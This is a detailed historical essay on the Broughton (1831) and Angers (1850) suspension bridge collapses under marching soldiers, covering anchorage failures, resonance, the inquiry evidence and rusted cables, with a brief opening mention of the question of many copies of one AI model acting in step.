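# The bridge collapses under marching soldiers at Broughton (1831) and Angers (1850), and what they suggest about many copies of one AI model

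## Early suspension bridges and why they moved underfoot

On 12 April 1831, a suspension bridge at Broughton, near Manchester, collapsed as a party of soldiers marched across it in step. Nobody died. On 16 April 1850, the Basse-Chaîne suspension bridge at Angers, in western France, collapsed in a storm while a battalion of light infantry was crossing it, and more than two hundred people died. No man on either bridge could have harmed it alone. The collapses raise the question of what happens when many individually harmless actors act in step. The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence, where one trained model can run as thousands of copies.

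Both bridges were built when suspension bridges were still new. The engineering historian Roland Paxton (2025), in *Drewry's description of Union Suspension Bridge, Berwick-upon-Tweed*, calls the engineer Charles Stewart Drewry's *Memoir on Suspension Bridges* (1832) the first English textbook on the subject. Drewry traced Europe's first iron suspension bridge to about 1741, a chain footway for miners over the River Tees in northern England, 70 feet long and little more than 2 feet wide. English engineers then left the idea alone until 1814. In the United States, James Finley patented a chain bridge in 1801, and builders had put up about forty on his plan by 1820.

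Suspension bridges spread because they were cheap and quick to build and needed few or no piers in the river. Samuel Brown, a naval captain and chain manufacturer, finished the Union Bridge over the Tweed near Berwick in 1820, with 437 feet between its points of support. It took twelve months and cost about £7,700, while a stone bridge of several arches would have cost at least £20,000, according to Paxton (2018), in *Historic Berwick-upon-Tweed Bridges*. Thomas Telford's Menai Bridge in Wales followed in 1826, with 580 feet between supports. In France, the Seguin firm used iron wire cables instead of chains and opened the country's first large wire bridge at Tournon, on the Rhône, in 1825. The bridge at Angers, built in 1838, belonged to this first French generation. Such bridges were very light and several had accidents, according to the Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire's *La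 construction des ponts sur la Loire et la Maine* (2013).

### How the load reached the ground

People crossing the Union Bridge walked on planks 3 inches thick. The planks lay on timber cross joists, and the joists lay on two iron bars that ran the length of the bridge, one along each edge. Together these parts formed the deck. Every 5 feet, an upright iron rod an inch thick, called a hanger, held up the edge bar. The top of each hanger fitted into an iron cap, which sat on a joint in one of the twelve main chains, six to a side. Each chain link was a straight round bar 15 feet long and 2 inches thick, with an eye at either end. The bridge at Tournon used twelve cables instead of chains, each made of 112 wires about 3 millimetres thick.

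The chains rose to a 60-foot stone tower on the Scottish bank of the Tweed, passed over rollers near the top and came down on the landward side. The stretch of chain behind a tower is called the backstay. Rollers let the chain shift slightly as it warms, cools or takes up a load. This keeps the pulls towards the river and the land nearly balanced, so the tower mainly bears weight pressing straight down.

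The pull in the chain continues past the tower and down the backstay, and something in the ground has to resist it. At the Union Bridge the chains went 24 feet down and passed through cast-iron plates, 6 feet by 5, with a thick oval bolt across the end of each chain to stop it drawing back. Builders piled stones and earth on the plates up to the level of the road. On the English bank the plates also bore against a masonry arch let into the rock. The plates, the bolts and the masonry or earth that holds them in place make up the anchorage. At Menai, Telford ran the chains into tunnels cut through solid rock, so that they could not come loose without tearing the shore away.

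The anchorages of a suspension bridge must resist more force than the weight of the bridge suggests. A chain hanging in a deep loop, with both sides vertical, pulls on each support with half the weight it carries. The flatter the chain hangs, the harder it pulls. Builders of the 1820s hung their chains fairly flat, commonly with a dip of between a twelfth and a fifteenth of the span. They had good reason, since a slack chain lets the deck move more. Drewry attributed the shaking of the Pont des Invalides in Paris, which trembled even under a single horseman, to the depth of its chains' dip. A builder who flattened the chains to steady the deck therefore needed stronger anchorages.

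The chain, backstay and anchor bolt carry the same pull in series, so none can take over if another fails. If the bolt breaks, nothing else holds the backstay. The chain runs out over the tower and goes slack, and every hanger on it loses its support at once. The load shifts suddenly to the remaining chains, the deck tips, and the tower is pulled from one side only. Telford's bridge at Menai had sixteen chains, which left some strength in reserve. A small bridge might have two on each side, and the footbridge that T. Shaw built at Bath in 1830 had one.

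An anchorage had already failed in Paris in 1826, for reasons unrelated to wind or marching. Claude-Louis Navier, who had written the first major treatise on suspension bridges, was building one over the Seine opposite the Invalides. When the workmen began to tighten the chains in July, a joint opened in the masonry at the top of the anchorage. The gap grew when they took the scaffolding away, and again as they hung the deck. By the end of August it measured about 2 inches in all four of the masonry wells that held the chains. On 6 September a water pipe burst beside the anchorage on the Champs-Élysées side and softened the ground. Part of the masonry tore away, and the chains pulled the columns on that bank over towards the river. The promoters abandoned the bridge and removed it. Drewry judged that the anchorage was much too light, and that Navier had shaped it to resist a vertical pull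 when the real pull was oblique.

The anchorage is also the hardest part of a bridge to inspect. Paxton reports that a 2018 radar survey found the plates at the Union Bridge's Scottish end 7.3 metres below the road, much deeper than the owners had thought. Telford made the bars in the Menai tunnels thicker than the rest because he expected them to rust more and to be harder to paint. Wire was more vulnerable to rust than bar, since many thin wires expose more surface to damp than one thick rod. Drewry thought it might be wise for owners to remove a bar or bolt every few years and test it again, because rust could weaken the iron without showing on the outside.

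### Natural frequency, damping and resonance

A stone arch is so stiff and heavy that a person walking over it doesn't noticeably move it. A chain has almost no stiffness and changes shape with the load. When a cart is a quarter of the way across, the chain sinks beneath it and rises on the far half, and a thin deck of planks and joists follows. To prevent this, a builder has to add parts that resist bending, such as a deep parapet framed with diagonals, braces under the floor, or ties from the deck to the bank. Many early decks had little of this stiffening. Brown's pier at Newhaven, near Edinburgh, a 4-foot walkway hung in three spans of 209 feet, moved perceptibly when one person crossed it. Ignaz von Mitis, who designed a steel bridge at Vienna, admitted that it swung more than he would have liked in high winds and under moving loads.

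How far such a deck moves depends on timing as well as force. A child's swing that is pulled back and released moves to and fro at a rate that hardly changes as the arc shrinks. The rate at which an object swings or vibrates after it is disturbed and left alone is called its natural frequency. A bridge has several natural frequencies because its deck can move in different ways, each at its own rate. The whole deck can bounce, sway sideways or twist, or one half can rise while the other sinks. Stiffness raises a natural frequency and mass lowers it. In the simplest case, the frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so a structure with four times the stiffness and the same mass vibrates twice as fast.

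The swing eventually stops because friction at its pivots and air resistance use up its energy. This loss is called damping. In a bridge, the rubbing of bolts, planks and joints has the same effect.

If someone gives the swing a light push each time it comes back, every push adds a little energy, and the arc widens until damping removes as much energy in each swing as the push adds. This growth under repeated pushes timed to a natural frequency is called resonance. The weaker the damping, the wider the final arc. Pushes at an unrelated rate add energy on some swings and remove it on others, so the arc stays small.

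Walkers push on a deck with every step. Cadence is the regular rate at which a person or a column steps, in steps per minute or per second. Soldiers marching in step share a cadence and also put their feet down at the same moment, so their pushes add up. If a hundred men step at the same rate but their feet land at different moments, much of their pushing cancels out.

A column marching in step therefore affects a bridge in two ways. On any bridge, it combines many small pushes into one large one. If its cadence also matches a natural frequency of the deck, each push builds on the last. That match is a coincidence, so a column may cross a great many bridges without causing the second effect.

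### What engineers knew by 1830

In 1821, ten years before Broughton, the Edinburgh engineer Robert Stevenson described the danger of marching in an account of suspension bridges for the *Edinburgh Philosophical Journal*. In a passage that Drewry quotes, Stevenson wrote that sudden impulses threatened such bridges more than dead weight did. His example was a timber bridge at Montrose, about 500 feet long, whose greatest trial was "the passing of a regiment of foot, marching in regular time". Mounted soldiers did not have the same effect, because horses step irregularly. A loose crowd or a drove of cattle didn't either, and worked against the rocking that infantry sometimes set up.

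This observation comes from one wooden bridge and isn't backed by measurements. But the comparison is good, since horses and cattle are heavier than men and Stevenson identified regularity of step as the difference. He had also attended the opening of the Union Bridge the year before, when some 700 spectators broke through the toll gates and filled the deck without damaging it. German, French and Polish translations of his article had appeared by 1824, according to Paxton, who singles out the article for its early description of how decks undulate.

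Wind could also move a suspension bridge enough to destroy it. In 1817 John and William Smith built a footbridge over the Tweed at Dryburgh Abbey, 260 feet long and 4 feet wide, with sloping chains that ran straight from the towers to points along the deck. It shook whenever anyone crossed, and people noticed how easily the motion of the chains increased. Six months after the bridge was finished, a gale set the chains swinging until the longest of them broke and the whole bridge collapsed. Just before that, the deck was moving up and down violently enough to throw a person off. The design was also flawed, because chains of different lengths and slopes took very unequal shares of the strain. While the bridge was being rebuilt with the usual hanging chains, a gust lifted one end of the new deck and sent a wave along to the other. Stiff parapets and ties to the bank reduced the movement.

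Engineers had remedies and some evidence that they worked. After gusts shook the chains of the unfinished Menai bridge, Telford tied the chains together crosswise and laced them diagonally. The deck had been rising and falling by about 18 inches, and afterwards nobody saw it move more than 6. In 1823 Marc Brunel added a second set of chains beneath the decks of two bridges on the Isle de Bourbon, now Réunion, to hold the decks down in hurricanes.

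Early suspension bridge engineers could not predict how much a given bridge would move. Their calculations and tests dealt almost entirely with weight at rest. In an 1816 treatise on military bridges, Sir Howard Douglas calculated the load of infantry marching over a rope bridge by multiplying the number of men by 180 pounds, arms included. The French government required builders to test each new suspension bridge with a set load per square metre of deck. At Jarnac in 1827, they spread sand over the deck for four hours and measured how far it sank. Such a test could reveal a weak chain, but not whether the deck would bounce in time with soldiers marching to a drum. Telford came somewhat closer when he dropped weights on stretched wires. He found that 5 pounds falling 10½ feet would snap a wire able to hold 277 pounds at rest, but this measured the effect of a single blow, not repeated ones.

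By 1832 Drewry had a rule of thumb that a very small bridge could be light, since it had too little mass to damage itself by moving. The common belief that lightness was a virtue was more dangerous for large bridges, which could be heavy enough to gather great momentum but too slight to withstand it. Drewry advised making large bridges heavier and binding the chains and deck firmly together. He also thought it unsafe to let more than 50 men march in step over a light wire footbridge at Geneva, but he wrote this after Broughton, so it cannot count as foresight. The law governing the vibrations was "not sufficiently known" for anyone to calculate their results in practice.

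A theory took another twenty years to appear, and by then the bridges at both Broughton and Angers had fallen. In 1852 the Scientific American article *Suspension Bridges* reported a paper by J. H. Rohrs on the oscillation of hanging chains, which tried to explain how marching troops and gusts of wind break bridges. Rohrs concluded that vibration changes the tension along a chain only slightly, as long as the chain has enough play at its points of suspension to keep the tension there constant.

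## Broughton, April 1831

John Purcell Fitzgerald, a landowner and member of Parliament, built the Broughton suspension bridge at his own expense. It crossed the River Irwell between Lower Broughton and Pendleton, in what is now Salford. According to *Broughton Suspension Bridge* in Grace's Guide, it linked Fitzgerald's house, Castle Irwell, with Broughton, and the route continued to his colliery at Pendleton. Before the bridge was built, travellers used a ford and had to go round by other bridges when the river flooded. In October 1825, reporting the laying of the new bridge's foundation stone, the Manchester Guardian remarked that few people used the ford because its sands shifted. The bridge opened in 1826, the same year as Telford's at Menai, and Fitzgerald charged a toll to recover his costs.

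Nobody has established who designed the bridge. Many writers credit Samuel Brown, who built the Union Bridge, but the Dictionary of Scottish Architects' *Broughton Suspension Bridge* calls that attribution questionable and points to an article about it by Thomas Day. The other candidate is Thomas Cheek Hewes, a Manchester millwright who made textile machinery, according to Manchester Victorian Architects' *Suspension Bridge, Broughton*. Drewry should have known who the designer was, since he dedicated his book to Brown and had helped him prepare plans for a bridge at Clifton, according to the ICE Scotland Museum, a civil engineering collection at Heriot-Watt University. Yet he named no engineer for Broughton, although he named the men responsible for the bridges at Bath and Micklewood, which he described just before and after it. Brown may have had nothing to do with the bridge, or Drewry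 may have preferred not to link a friend to a failure.

Drewry's measurements date from 1832, after a repair that left the design much as it was. He put the span at 145½ feet, while other accounts make it about 144. The deck was 18 feet 3 inches wide, and two chains held up each side. The chains were made of round iron bars 2 inches thick and 4½ feet long, joined by open links and 2-inch pins, and they dipped 12½ feet in the middle. At each corner of the bridge stood a cast-iron tower made of plates bolted together, which tapered upwards from a base about 5 feet square. The chains hung from short upright links near the top of each tower, which could swing a little as the iron expanded or shrank, whereas the chains at the Union Bridge passed over rollers. From the towers the backstays ran down into heavy masonry, where a 2-inch bolt joined the end of the chain to an iron strap.

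### Hodgkinson's doubts about the chains

Three years before the collapse, the engineer Eaton Hodgkinson questioned whether the bridge's chains were strong enough. He worked in Manchester with William Fairbairn on the design of iron beams, and Grace's Guide credits the improved cross-section he published in 1830 with influencing much of the century's structural engineering. On 8 February 1828 he read a paper to the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society in which he calculated the bridge's strength and the ways it might fail. According to the Manchester Guardian, he most doubted the backstays, which he thought weak compared with the chains over the river. He wanted the chains rigorously tested, but nobody tested them.

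He was right to doubt the backstays, because no other part of the bridge can take over if one fails. Testing them would have required only a heavy load on the deck and someone to watch the ends of the chains.

Few people can have read the warning before the collapse. The society printed Hodgkinson's *On the Chain Bridge at Broughton* in its *Memoirs* for 1831, in the same volume as an appendix on the collapse dated October of that year. The Guardian had already reported Hodgkinson's doubts on 16 April, within a week of the accident, so he did not add them in hindsight when he prepared the paper for the press.

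### The crossing

On the day of the collapse, a detachment of the 60th Rifles, an infantry regiment, was returning to its barracks in Salford from an exercise on Kersal Moor. Its commander was Lieutenant Percy Slingsby Fitzgerald, a son of the bridge's owner. The fullest account, in the Guardian of 16 April, gives the number of men as 74. They reached the bridge from the Broughton side at about a quarter past twelve, marching four abreast, and felt the deck begin to vibrate in time with their steps. This amused them, and some whistled a marching tune. They began to "humour it by the manner in which they stepped", and the deck vibrated more.

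If the Guardian was right about this, the men could feel the bridge move and fit their steps to it, so their drill cadence did not have to match one of its natural frequencies by chance. This is an example of feedback from the deck, in which a bridge's movement changes how people walk and their walking then changes the movement. The tune gave the men a common signal, an outside cue that all of them could follow, including any who could not feel the beat clearly through their feet. However, the whistling does not appear in the other early accounts. Drewry wrote only that the men marched in step, and the Lancaster Gazette of 23 April, which Grace's Guide reprints, described them only as filing across.

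The three officers in front and the leading file had just stepped on to the Pendleton bank when they heard a noise behind them like irregular gunfire. One of the towers on the Broughton side fell towards the bridge and pulled a large stone out of the pier beneath it. That corner of the deck lost its support and dropped 16 or 18 feet into the river. About forty men, loaded with weapons and equipment, fell into the water or against the chains and railings. The Irwell was low that day, about 2 feet deep at that point, and the Gazette gave this as the reason nobody drowned. Twenty men were injured. Six were in hospital with broken limbs when the Gazette went to press, and according to the paper, some might never fully recover.

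The early sources disagree about the date. The Gazette gives Monday 11 April, while Drewry and nearly all later writers give 12 April. The 11th was a Monday that year, so the Gazette's weekday and date match, and its report appeared within a fortnight of the accident. Drewry wrote more than a year afterwards. The 12th is the accepted date, but the evidence for it is not strong enough to rule out the 11th.

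The different numbers of soldiers are easier to reconcile. The Guardian's 74 and the Gazette's "about 70" both refer to the whole party, and Drewry's 60 to the men on the deck when it fell. The formation is harder to explain. Drewry had heard that the line of men stretched nearly the whole length of the bridge, but sixty men walking four abreast form only fifteen ranks, which would have had to keep almost 10 feet apart to cover 143 feet of deck. Either the column was very spread out or the men did not walk four abreast all the way across.

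Later accounts have exaggerated the accident. Live Science's *Why Do Soldiers Break Stride On A Bridge?* calls the party a brigade, which would normally mean thousands of men. The reports of 1831 don't support later claims that forty soldiers died, and that number probably comes from the forty or so who fell. Bridgemeister's *1826*, an entry in an online inventory of suspension bridges, attributes the collapse to the weight of marching troops. Weight is an unlikely cause, because sixty men with their equipment weighed less than 5 tons and the bridge weighed about 43.

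### What broke

When the backstay came loose, the tower fell towards the river. Hodgkinson went to the site immediately after the accident, and in his appendix of October 1831 he reported that one of the main chains had failed near its underground end, where an error in construction had weakened it. Drewry wrote more specifically that one of the bolts fastening the ends of the backstays had failed. People who had seen the broken surface described it to him as granular and crystalline, like cast iron. Good wrought iron is fibrous and tends to bend a long way before it breaks, so they thought the bolt was made of bad iron. The *Philosophical Magazine* also reported in 1831 that the bolt was badly forged, and criticised the builders for relying on one bolt there instead of two.

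These accounts put the failure in the same place, since the underground end of a main chain is the end of its backstay, but they differ about the kind of fault. Bad forging might affect one bolt and no others, while an error in construction would affect every anchorage built to the same pattern. The repair suggests that the bridge had both faults. In August 1831 the Chester Courant reported that workmen had removed defective joints, similar to the one that had failed, from the chains that had held. The fault that Hodgkinson saw was therefore present in other parts of the bridge, and the poor iron may only have determined which bolt broke first.

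Drewry calculated how overloaded the bolts were. Each end of a suspension bridge holds up half the weight and resists a horizontal pull equal to the whole weight times the span, divided by eight times the dip. At Broughton this pull was about 1.46 times the weight. The two forces act at right angles and combine to about 1.54 times the weight, which Drewry took as 1.55. He estimated the bridge's weight from another engineer's measurements from before the collapse, added 4.8 tons for sixty men, and divided the resulting pull between two bolts, one on each side of the bridge.

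| | Pull on each bolt (tons) |
|---|---|
| Most that a bolt should bear, in Drewry's view | 18 |
| Empty bridge | 33 |
| Sixty men standing still | 37 |
| Enough to break a bolt of good iron | 69 |
| Deck packed with a crowd | 97 |

Drewry gave the figures for the prudent limit, the standing men and the breaking load. The other two were calculated by his method, assuming his standard crowd load of 70 pounds per square foot of deck. On these numbers, each bolt carried nearly twice its safe load even when the bridge was empty. By the rule Drewry applied to the footbridge at Bath, the two bars on each side could carry about 56 tons before they began to stretch, roughly three times what he would trust the bolt to carry. He thought the bolts should have been about 3½ inches thick. A round bolt's resistance to bending rises with the cube of its diameter, so bolts of that size would have been about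 five times as strong.

The result depends on how many bolts shared the load. Drewry assumed two at each end in his arithmetic, but he also wrote that a bolt held the last link of "each chain", and there were four chains. With the men standing still, four bolts at each end would have carried about 19 tons each, only slightly over his limit. The *Philosophical Magazine* complained of a single bolt where there should have been two, and Drewry remarked that ordinary traffic constantly overstrained the bolts. Both statements fit two bolts at each end better than four.

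### Whether the bridge would have fallen anyway

Later writers usually conclude that the marching brought on the bolt's failure, but that the bolt would eventually have failed without it. Alan Smith repeated this conclusion in the Manchester Evening News on 12 April 1975. Nobody had died, so there was no reason for a coroner's inquest, and the technical evidence comes from engineers and the press.

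The engineers' evidence supports the second half of the verdict well. Drewry expected iron under such a strain to suffer gradual, permanent damage. The *Penny Cyclopaedia* reported in 1842 that several other bolts had bent without breaking. Some of that bending may have happened when the load shifted suddenly during the collapse, which weakens it as evidence of gradual damage. One cross bolt had also reportedly begun to bend and crack before April 1831, and had probably been replaced. If so, ordinary traffic was damaging the anchorages before the riflemen arrived.

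By Drewry's figures, about 730 people standing still would have put 69 tons on each bolt, enough to break even good iron. Some 700 spectators had stood on the Union Bridge when it opened, and a crowd of that size at Broughton would probably have brought the bridge down, with far more people on the deck than in April 1831. The test Hodgkinson wanted would also have found the fault, because the anchorage was too weak for a full load at rest.

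The first half of the verdict, that the marching set off the failure, rests mainly on timing. The bridge had carried pedestrians and vehicles for about five years, then fell within minutes after the deck began to vibrate under men who were trying to make it vibrate more. Their weight added less than 4 tons to the pull on each bolt. The bolt seems very unlikely to have broken at that moment if the same men had strolled across.

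It is much less certain how hard the marching pulled on the bolt. Drewry subtracted the 37 tons at rest from the 69 that a good bolt could bear, and inferred that the men's steps had added about 30 tons. But he had just reported that the bolt was made of bad iron, so it would have broken at a lower load. Nobody tested the broken pieces to find out how much lower. The bolt could hold at least 33 tons, because it had been holding up the empty bridge. If it could hold only a little more than that, a few extra tons would have broken it. Drewry's 30 tons is therefore the most that the marching needed to add. The force that people in step put on a bridge has to be measured, and nobody measured it at Broughton. The accounts don't give the men's cadence, the rate at which the deck vibrated or how far it moved, so it is impossible to check how closely the two rates matched, if they did at all.

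The verdict also depends on the bolt having a fixed strength, but the bolt may have weakened with use. Metal can crack gradually under repeated loads that it would survive once, a process now called fatigue. Engineers in 1831 had no theory of it. According to Grace's Guide, Hodgkinson later served on a royal commission on iron in railway structures, which carried out some early investigations of fatigue. A bolt that flexed under every cart for five years could well have been cracking all that time. In that case, the soldiers may have applied the last few loads in a long series, and a heavy wagon might have broken the bolt a month later. No surviving description of the broken bolt is detailed enough to show whether this happened.

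Drewry drew two lessons from the accident but did not connect them. He wrote that it showed "the imminent danger to a suspension bridge from bodies of troops marching in step", and a page later that the bolts were too weak for the bridge's everyday traffic. Both can be true, but the second makes Broughton poor evidence for the first. The collapse of a bridge already close to failure shows that marching can add some load, but very little about what marching would do to a sound bridge.

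### The Menai warning, the repair and the replacement

The newspapers paid more attention to the marching than to the bolt. The Guardian doubted that even the Menai Bridge, which it admired, would be safe if a thousand men crossed it in close column and in regular step. It argued that the bridge was so long that the vibration would be tremendous before the head of the column reached the far side, and "some terrific calamity would be very likely to happen". The paper was guessing from length alone, and took no account of the larger bridge's extra weight, the bracing that Telford had added to its chains, or its anchorages through solid rock. At Broughton the vibration had broken a weak bolt, and the Guardian gave no reason to think that Menai had one. The Manchester society printed Hodgkinson's *A Few Remarks on the Menai Bridge* immediately after the Broughton paper. Engineers went on building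 suspension bridges, and the army is said to have ordered its men to break step when they crossed one.

Fitzgerald's bridge was open again by early August 1831, less than four months after the collapse. The Chester Courant reported that the bridge was stronger than before. This was probably true, because the workmen had replaced the defective joints in the other chains as well as the broken one. But the owners did not trust the bridge completely. Whenever they expected a crowd, particularly for the Manchester races, they had the deck propped up with temporary piles, a precaution against weight rather than marching.

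The bridge lasted for most of the century in this condition. Its tolls became unprofitable once Salford Corporation opened free bridges nearby at Cromwell Road and Wallness Road, and it fell into disrepair. In about 1898 the owner offered it to the corporation on condition that the corporation rebuild it, but the corporation declined because of the cost. According to Manchester Victorian Architects, the bridge was shut by 1906, and a local councillor, A. Stringfellow, was campaigning for its return, arguing that people were walking 430 to 530 yards further than they needed to.

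Bridgemeister dates the replacement to 1914, ten years too early. The Manchester Guardian of 3 April 1924 reported that the new bridge had formally opened the day before. The borough engineer designed the steel footbridge, which cost about £2,300, stands on the abutments of the old one and is still in use.

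## Angers, 16 April 1850

The Basse-Chaîne bridge crossed the River Maine at Angers in a single span of 102 metres, more than twice the length of the bridge at Broughton. Joseph Chaley and Théodore Bordillon designed it. Chaley was known internationally, mainly for the Grand-Pont at Fribourg in Switzerland, which at 273 metres was the longest suspension bridge in the world. The deck at Angers was 7.2 metres wide and hung from two iron wire cables, one on the upstream side and one on the downstream side. On each bank the cables passed over cast-iron columns about 5½ metres tall and ran down into the ground. Because each side had only one cable, there was no second cable to take the load on that side if an anchorage gave way.

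Four days after the collapse, the prefect of Maine-et-Loire, the government's chief official in the area, appointed a commission of inquiry. Its report came out the same year in the *Annales des Ponts et Chaussées*, the journal of the state's bridge and road engineers. In 1937 Bernard Renaud, an engineer in the same corps, presented long extracts to the academy at Angers. His paper appeared again in 1957 in the *Bulletin du P.C.M.*, the journal of the French bridge and mining engineers' association. Renaud was surprised to read that the soldiers' commander had ordered them to break step, because he had learned, like everyone else, that their marching in step brought the bridge down.

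### Across the Maine in a storm

The soldiers belonged to the third battalion of the 11th Light Infantry, which was moving from Rennes to Marseille to embark for Algeria. On the way into Angers, the lieutenant-colonel in command halted them in a wood at Avrillé and asked them to enter the town in good order, without singing or shouting, and they promised to do so. The commission recorded this exchange because of a rumour that the men had sung on the bridge. A song could have given them a common signal, as the whistled tune may have done at Broughton. The lieutenant-colonel insisted that the men had kept their promise.

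At the edge of the town, an aide-de-camp brought a message that the general would review the battalion and that the lieutenant-colonel should guard against disorder on the way in. An advance guard went first, followed by the drummers and buglers, the band, the commander with his staff, the main companies and a rear guard. Files of soldiers walked on either side of the band to keep civilians out of the column, and police officers waited at both ends of the bridge. The commission thought these precautions had saved many townspeople who would otherwise have followed the soldiers on to the deck.

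Heavy rain began as the column came down the Boulevard de Laval. The wind was already moving the empty bridge, and people outside the toll office on the far bank could hear it creaking.

The lieutenant-colonel stopped at the bridge to divide the column into half-sections, small groups that would cross one behind another. The toll keeper asked him to have the men break step and keep their distances. The bridge's two toll keepers had orders to ask this whenever troops crossed, although army regulations had no precise rule on the matter. The lieutenant-colonel gave the order to break step and sent it forward to the officer leading the advance guard. The commission wrote that the officers of the following sections appeared to have heard it. The men went on to the deck with their heads down against the rain. The last sections may have come on faster than the first, and may not have heard the warning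 from the toll keeper, who told the commission he had cried out that the wretches were going to bring the bridge down.

The swaying grew as the soldiers advanced. Survivors said they had walked like drunken men, afraid of falling first to the right and then to the left, and one had seen a comrade fall on the deck. When the band reached the left bank, the last half-section of the fourth company was just stepping on from the right bank, so soldiers were spread along the whole length of the bridge. Men who had not yet crossed heard a noise like a ragged volley of musket fire. The upstream cable had broken below ground, in the passage leading to its anchorage. It dragged its supporting column off the pedestal and into the river.

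About a second later the downstream cable broke at nearly the same depth and came down among the soldiers waiting on the bank, injuring several. The right-bank end of the deck dropped into the Maine. The cables and columns on the left bank held, so the deck hung from that side, too steep to climb. Rescuers had to pick the men up in boats, which were hard to launch in the wind.

The commission counted 483 members of the battalion and 4 other people on the deck. All 487 fell, and 226 died. The Association des Amis du Musée du Génie (2025), the friends' society of the military engineering museum in Angers, puts the dead at 222 soldiers and two toll employees, but notes that other sources give 226 soldiers. The men wore packs and had fixed bayonets, and many of the dead had stab wounds or crushed limbs.

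Bridgemeister's *1839 Basse-Chaîne (Angers)* gives the weight of the soldiers as the cause, as the same inventory does for Broughton, and the engineering database Structurae (2002) lists overloading along with rusted cables. A sound bridge should have carried that weight easily. By Sir Howard Douglas's allowance for armed infantry, 487 people weighed about 39 tons, while Drewry's standard crowd load would have put nearly 250 tons on a deck of that size. The battalion had about 1½ square metres of deck per man, so the bridge was full but far from packed.

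### How men told to break step might have fallen into it

The commission had to explain why the swaying grew if the men were not marching in step. It suggested that they were being thrown about by "a cause that made itself felt by all in the same way", and that to stay upright they had involuntarily stepped in time with the deck. Their steps then reinforced the swing. Feedback from the deck had also occurred at Broughton, although the riflemen there were enjoying themselves rather than struggling to keep their balance.

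The idea is plausible, but the commission inferred it, introducing it with the words "il est à croire" (roughly, "there is reason to believe"). None of the testimony Renaud reproduced came from a man who noticed that he was stepping in time with his neighbours. The commission argued that people move with the deck by instinct, that resisting this instinct is risky, and that more men would have fallen over if they had resisted it. But only survivors could testify, so nobody knows how many of the dead had fallen on the deck before the collapse. A man can also keep his balance by leaning, spreading his feet or grabbing the man next to him, none of which requires him to step in time with others.

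The commission was more confident that the swaying had increased steadily from the moment the soldiers stepped on until the bridge fell. It pointed out that the men's bodies caught the wind, which had more to push against as the column filled the deck. Men staggering from side to side would also have increased the swaying, whether or not they stepped together, and so would a common cadence. We therefore cannot tell from the growth of the swaying which of these caused it.

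The commission also oversimplified the mechanics. An oscillation grows only if the pushes keep time with the movement, and damping limits how far it can grow. The commission called it well known that an oscillation keeps growing as long as the force producing it continues to act. If that were true, the wind alone could have increased the swaying, and there would have been no need to suppose that the soldiers were in step.

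The survivors' descriptions don't fit the usual picture of resonance under marching troops either. In that picture, boots landing together drive the deck up and down at the drill cadence. The men at Angers were afraid of falling sideways, which suggests that the deck was swinging or tilting from side to side. Modern tests can show whether people walking on a swaying deck fall into step, but nobody recorded how fast the bridge swung or the men stepped at Angers, so the tests can't show that this battalion did.

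Later summaries often omit these distinctions. The Archives départementales de Maine-et-Loire list resonance caused by troops marching in step among the commission's findings, but do not mention the order to break step. The Bridge Owners' Forum's *Cable suspension bridge near Angers (Maine River)*, an entry in a database of bridge failures, gives the details as "Vibrations due to marching army" and leaves out the storm and the rust. Structurae does record that the men were out of step, as ordered.

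### Corporal Duban's version

Charles Duban, a quartermaster corporal in the battalion who later became a colonel, contradicted the commission in memoirs published in 1896. He accused the lieutenant-colonel, whom he called only "S.", of unforgivable imprudence for letting the half-sections cross without spacing them out and, above all, without having them break step. Duban put the battalion's losses at seven officers and about 380 men.

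Duban had been with the advance party, which crossed earlier to collect bread and arrange lodgings. The bridge was already swinging so much that the men joked about it. He doesn't say where he was when the bridge fell. If he was waiting in the town, as his duties suggest, he was the whole length of the bridge away from where the lieutenant-colonel gave or failed to give the order, and could not have heard it in that weather. He might have been able to see how the men were walking, but he doesn't claim to have watched.

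Other evidence contradicts Duban's memory on several points. He gave the bridge's length as about 140 metres, but it was 102. He wrote that stone pillars had fallen on the men, but the columns that carried the cables were iron. He also thought that the deck had broken at the town end. The battalion was crossing from the right bank towards the centre of Angers on the left, and the cables broke on the right bank. The commission dug down to the stumps of those cables, so it can hardly have been mistaken about the side. If Duban's death toll were right, only about a hundred of the 487 people on the deck would have survived. The names of the dead are carved on a funeral column that Angers put up in its eastern cemetery in 1853, and the published counts are close to the commission's total.

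These errors don't prove that Duban was wrong about the marching, since he may have forgotten the bridge's length but remembered who was to blame. But nearly half a century had passed, and by then most people in France believed that marching in step had destroyed the bridge. Duban also knew that the army had adopted a rule about it. He could easily have inferred from the collapse that the men had been in step. Another version of the museum's text, the Musée du Génie's *Angers*, marks a cut just before his verdict on the commander. The verdict begins with "No", so Duban was evidently answering another explanation that the museum left out.

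The lieutenant-colonel's evidence has a different weakness. He had lost almost half of the men who were on the bridge with him, and his conduct would look far worse if he had ignored a warning. The commission noticed how hard he tried to prove that his soldiers had died obeying orders, and it wrote about them with obvious sympathy. The toll keeper also had to protect himself, because his employers required him to ask troops to break step. Both men therefore had reason to say that he had asked. But their interests differed if the lieutenant-colonel had refused, because the toll keeper could then have cleared himself by saying so. The commission recorded no such complaint.

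The commission also gained little by believing the lieutenant-colonel. Its other findings were damaging to the engineers who built such bridges and to the government that approved them, and both could have conveniently blamed a battalion that marched in step against advice. The commission instead reported that the order to break step had been given, and stated its doubts about how far down the column the order had carried.

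Duban supports the commission on some details. He wrote that the head of the battalion went on to the bridge without drum or bugle, so the men had no beat to march to. He agreed that they crossed in half-sections and that there was not yet any regulation on what precautions commanders should take. His complaint about spacing may be justified, because the toll keeper had asked for two things and the passages Renaud quoted record an order only about the first. The column still covered the bridge from end to end, whatever gaps the half-sections left.

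The lieutenant-colonel probably did order the men to break step, though some at the back may not have heard him. If the swaying then drew the soldiers into a common rhythm, as the commission supposed, someone watching from the far bank would have seen them lurching in unison and could honestly have concluded that they had never broken step. Both accounts would then be partly right. But the commission's inference is unproven, and Duban's memoir adds no observation that would confirm it.

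### Lime, water and rust

The cables broke 3 or 4 metres below the ground, where nobody had been able to see them since the bridge was built. French builders had used much the same anchorage since 1831, according to Parisian Fields' *The Mystery of the Missing Suspension Bridges of Paris* (2012), which draws on the work of the engineering historian Tom Peters. They led each wire cable down a narrow passage into the masonry, separated it into strands and filled the space around it with lime, which was supposed to keep out air and water permanently. British builders used thick iron links instead of wire cables.

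Parisian Fields describes the standard filling as a hydraulic lime mortar, which can set under water. But the commission wrote that the builders at Angers had poured in a liquid paste of fat lime, a nearly pure lime that hardens only as it absorbs carbon dioxide from the air and shrinks considerably as it dries. If the commission's term was exact, this was a poor choice for a deep, damp shaft beside a river.

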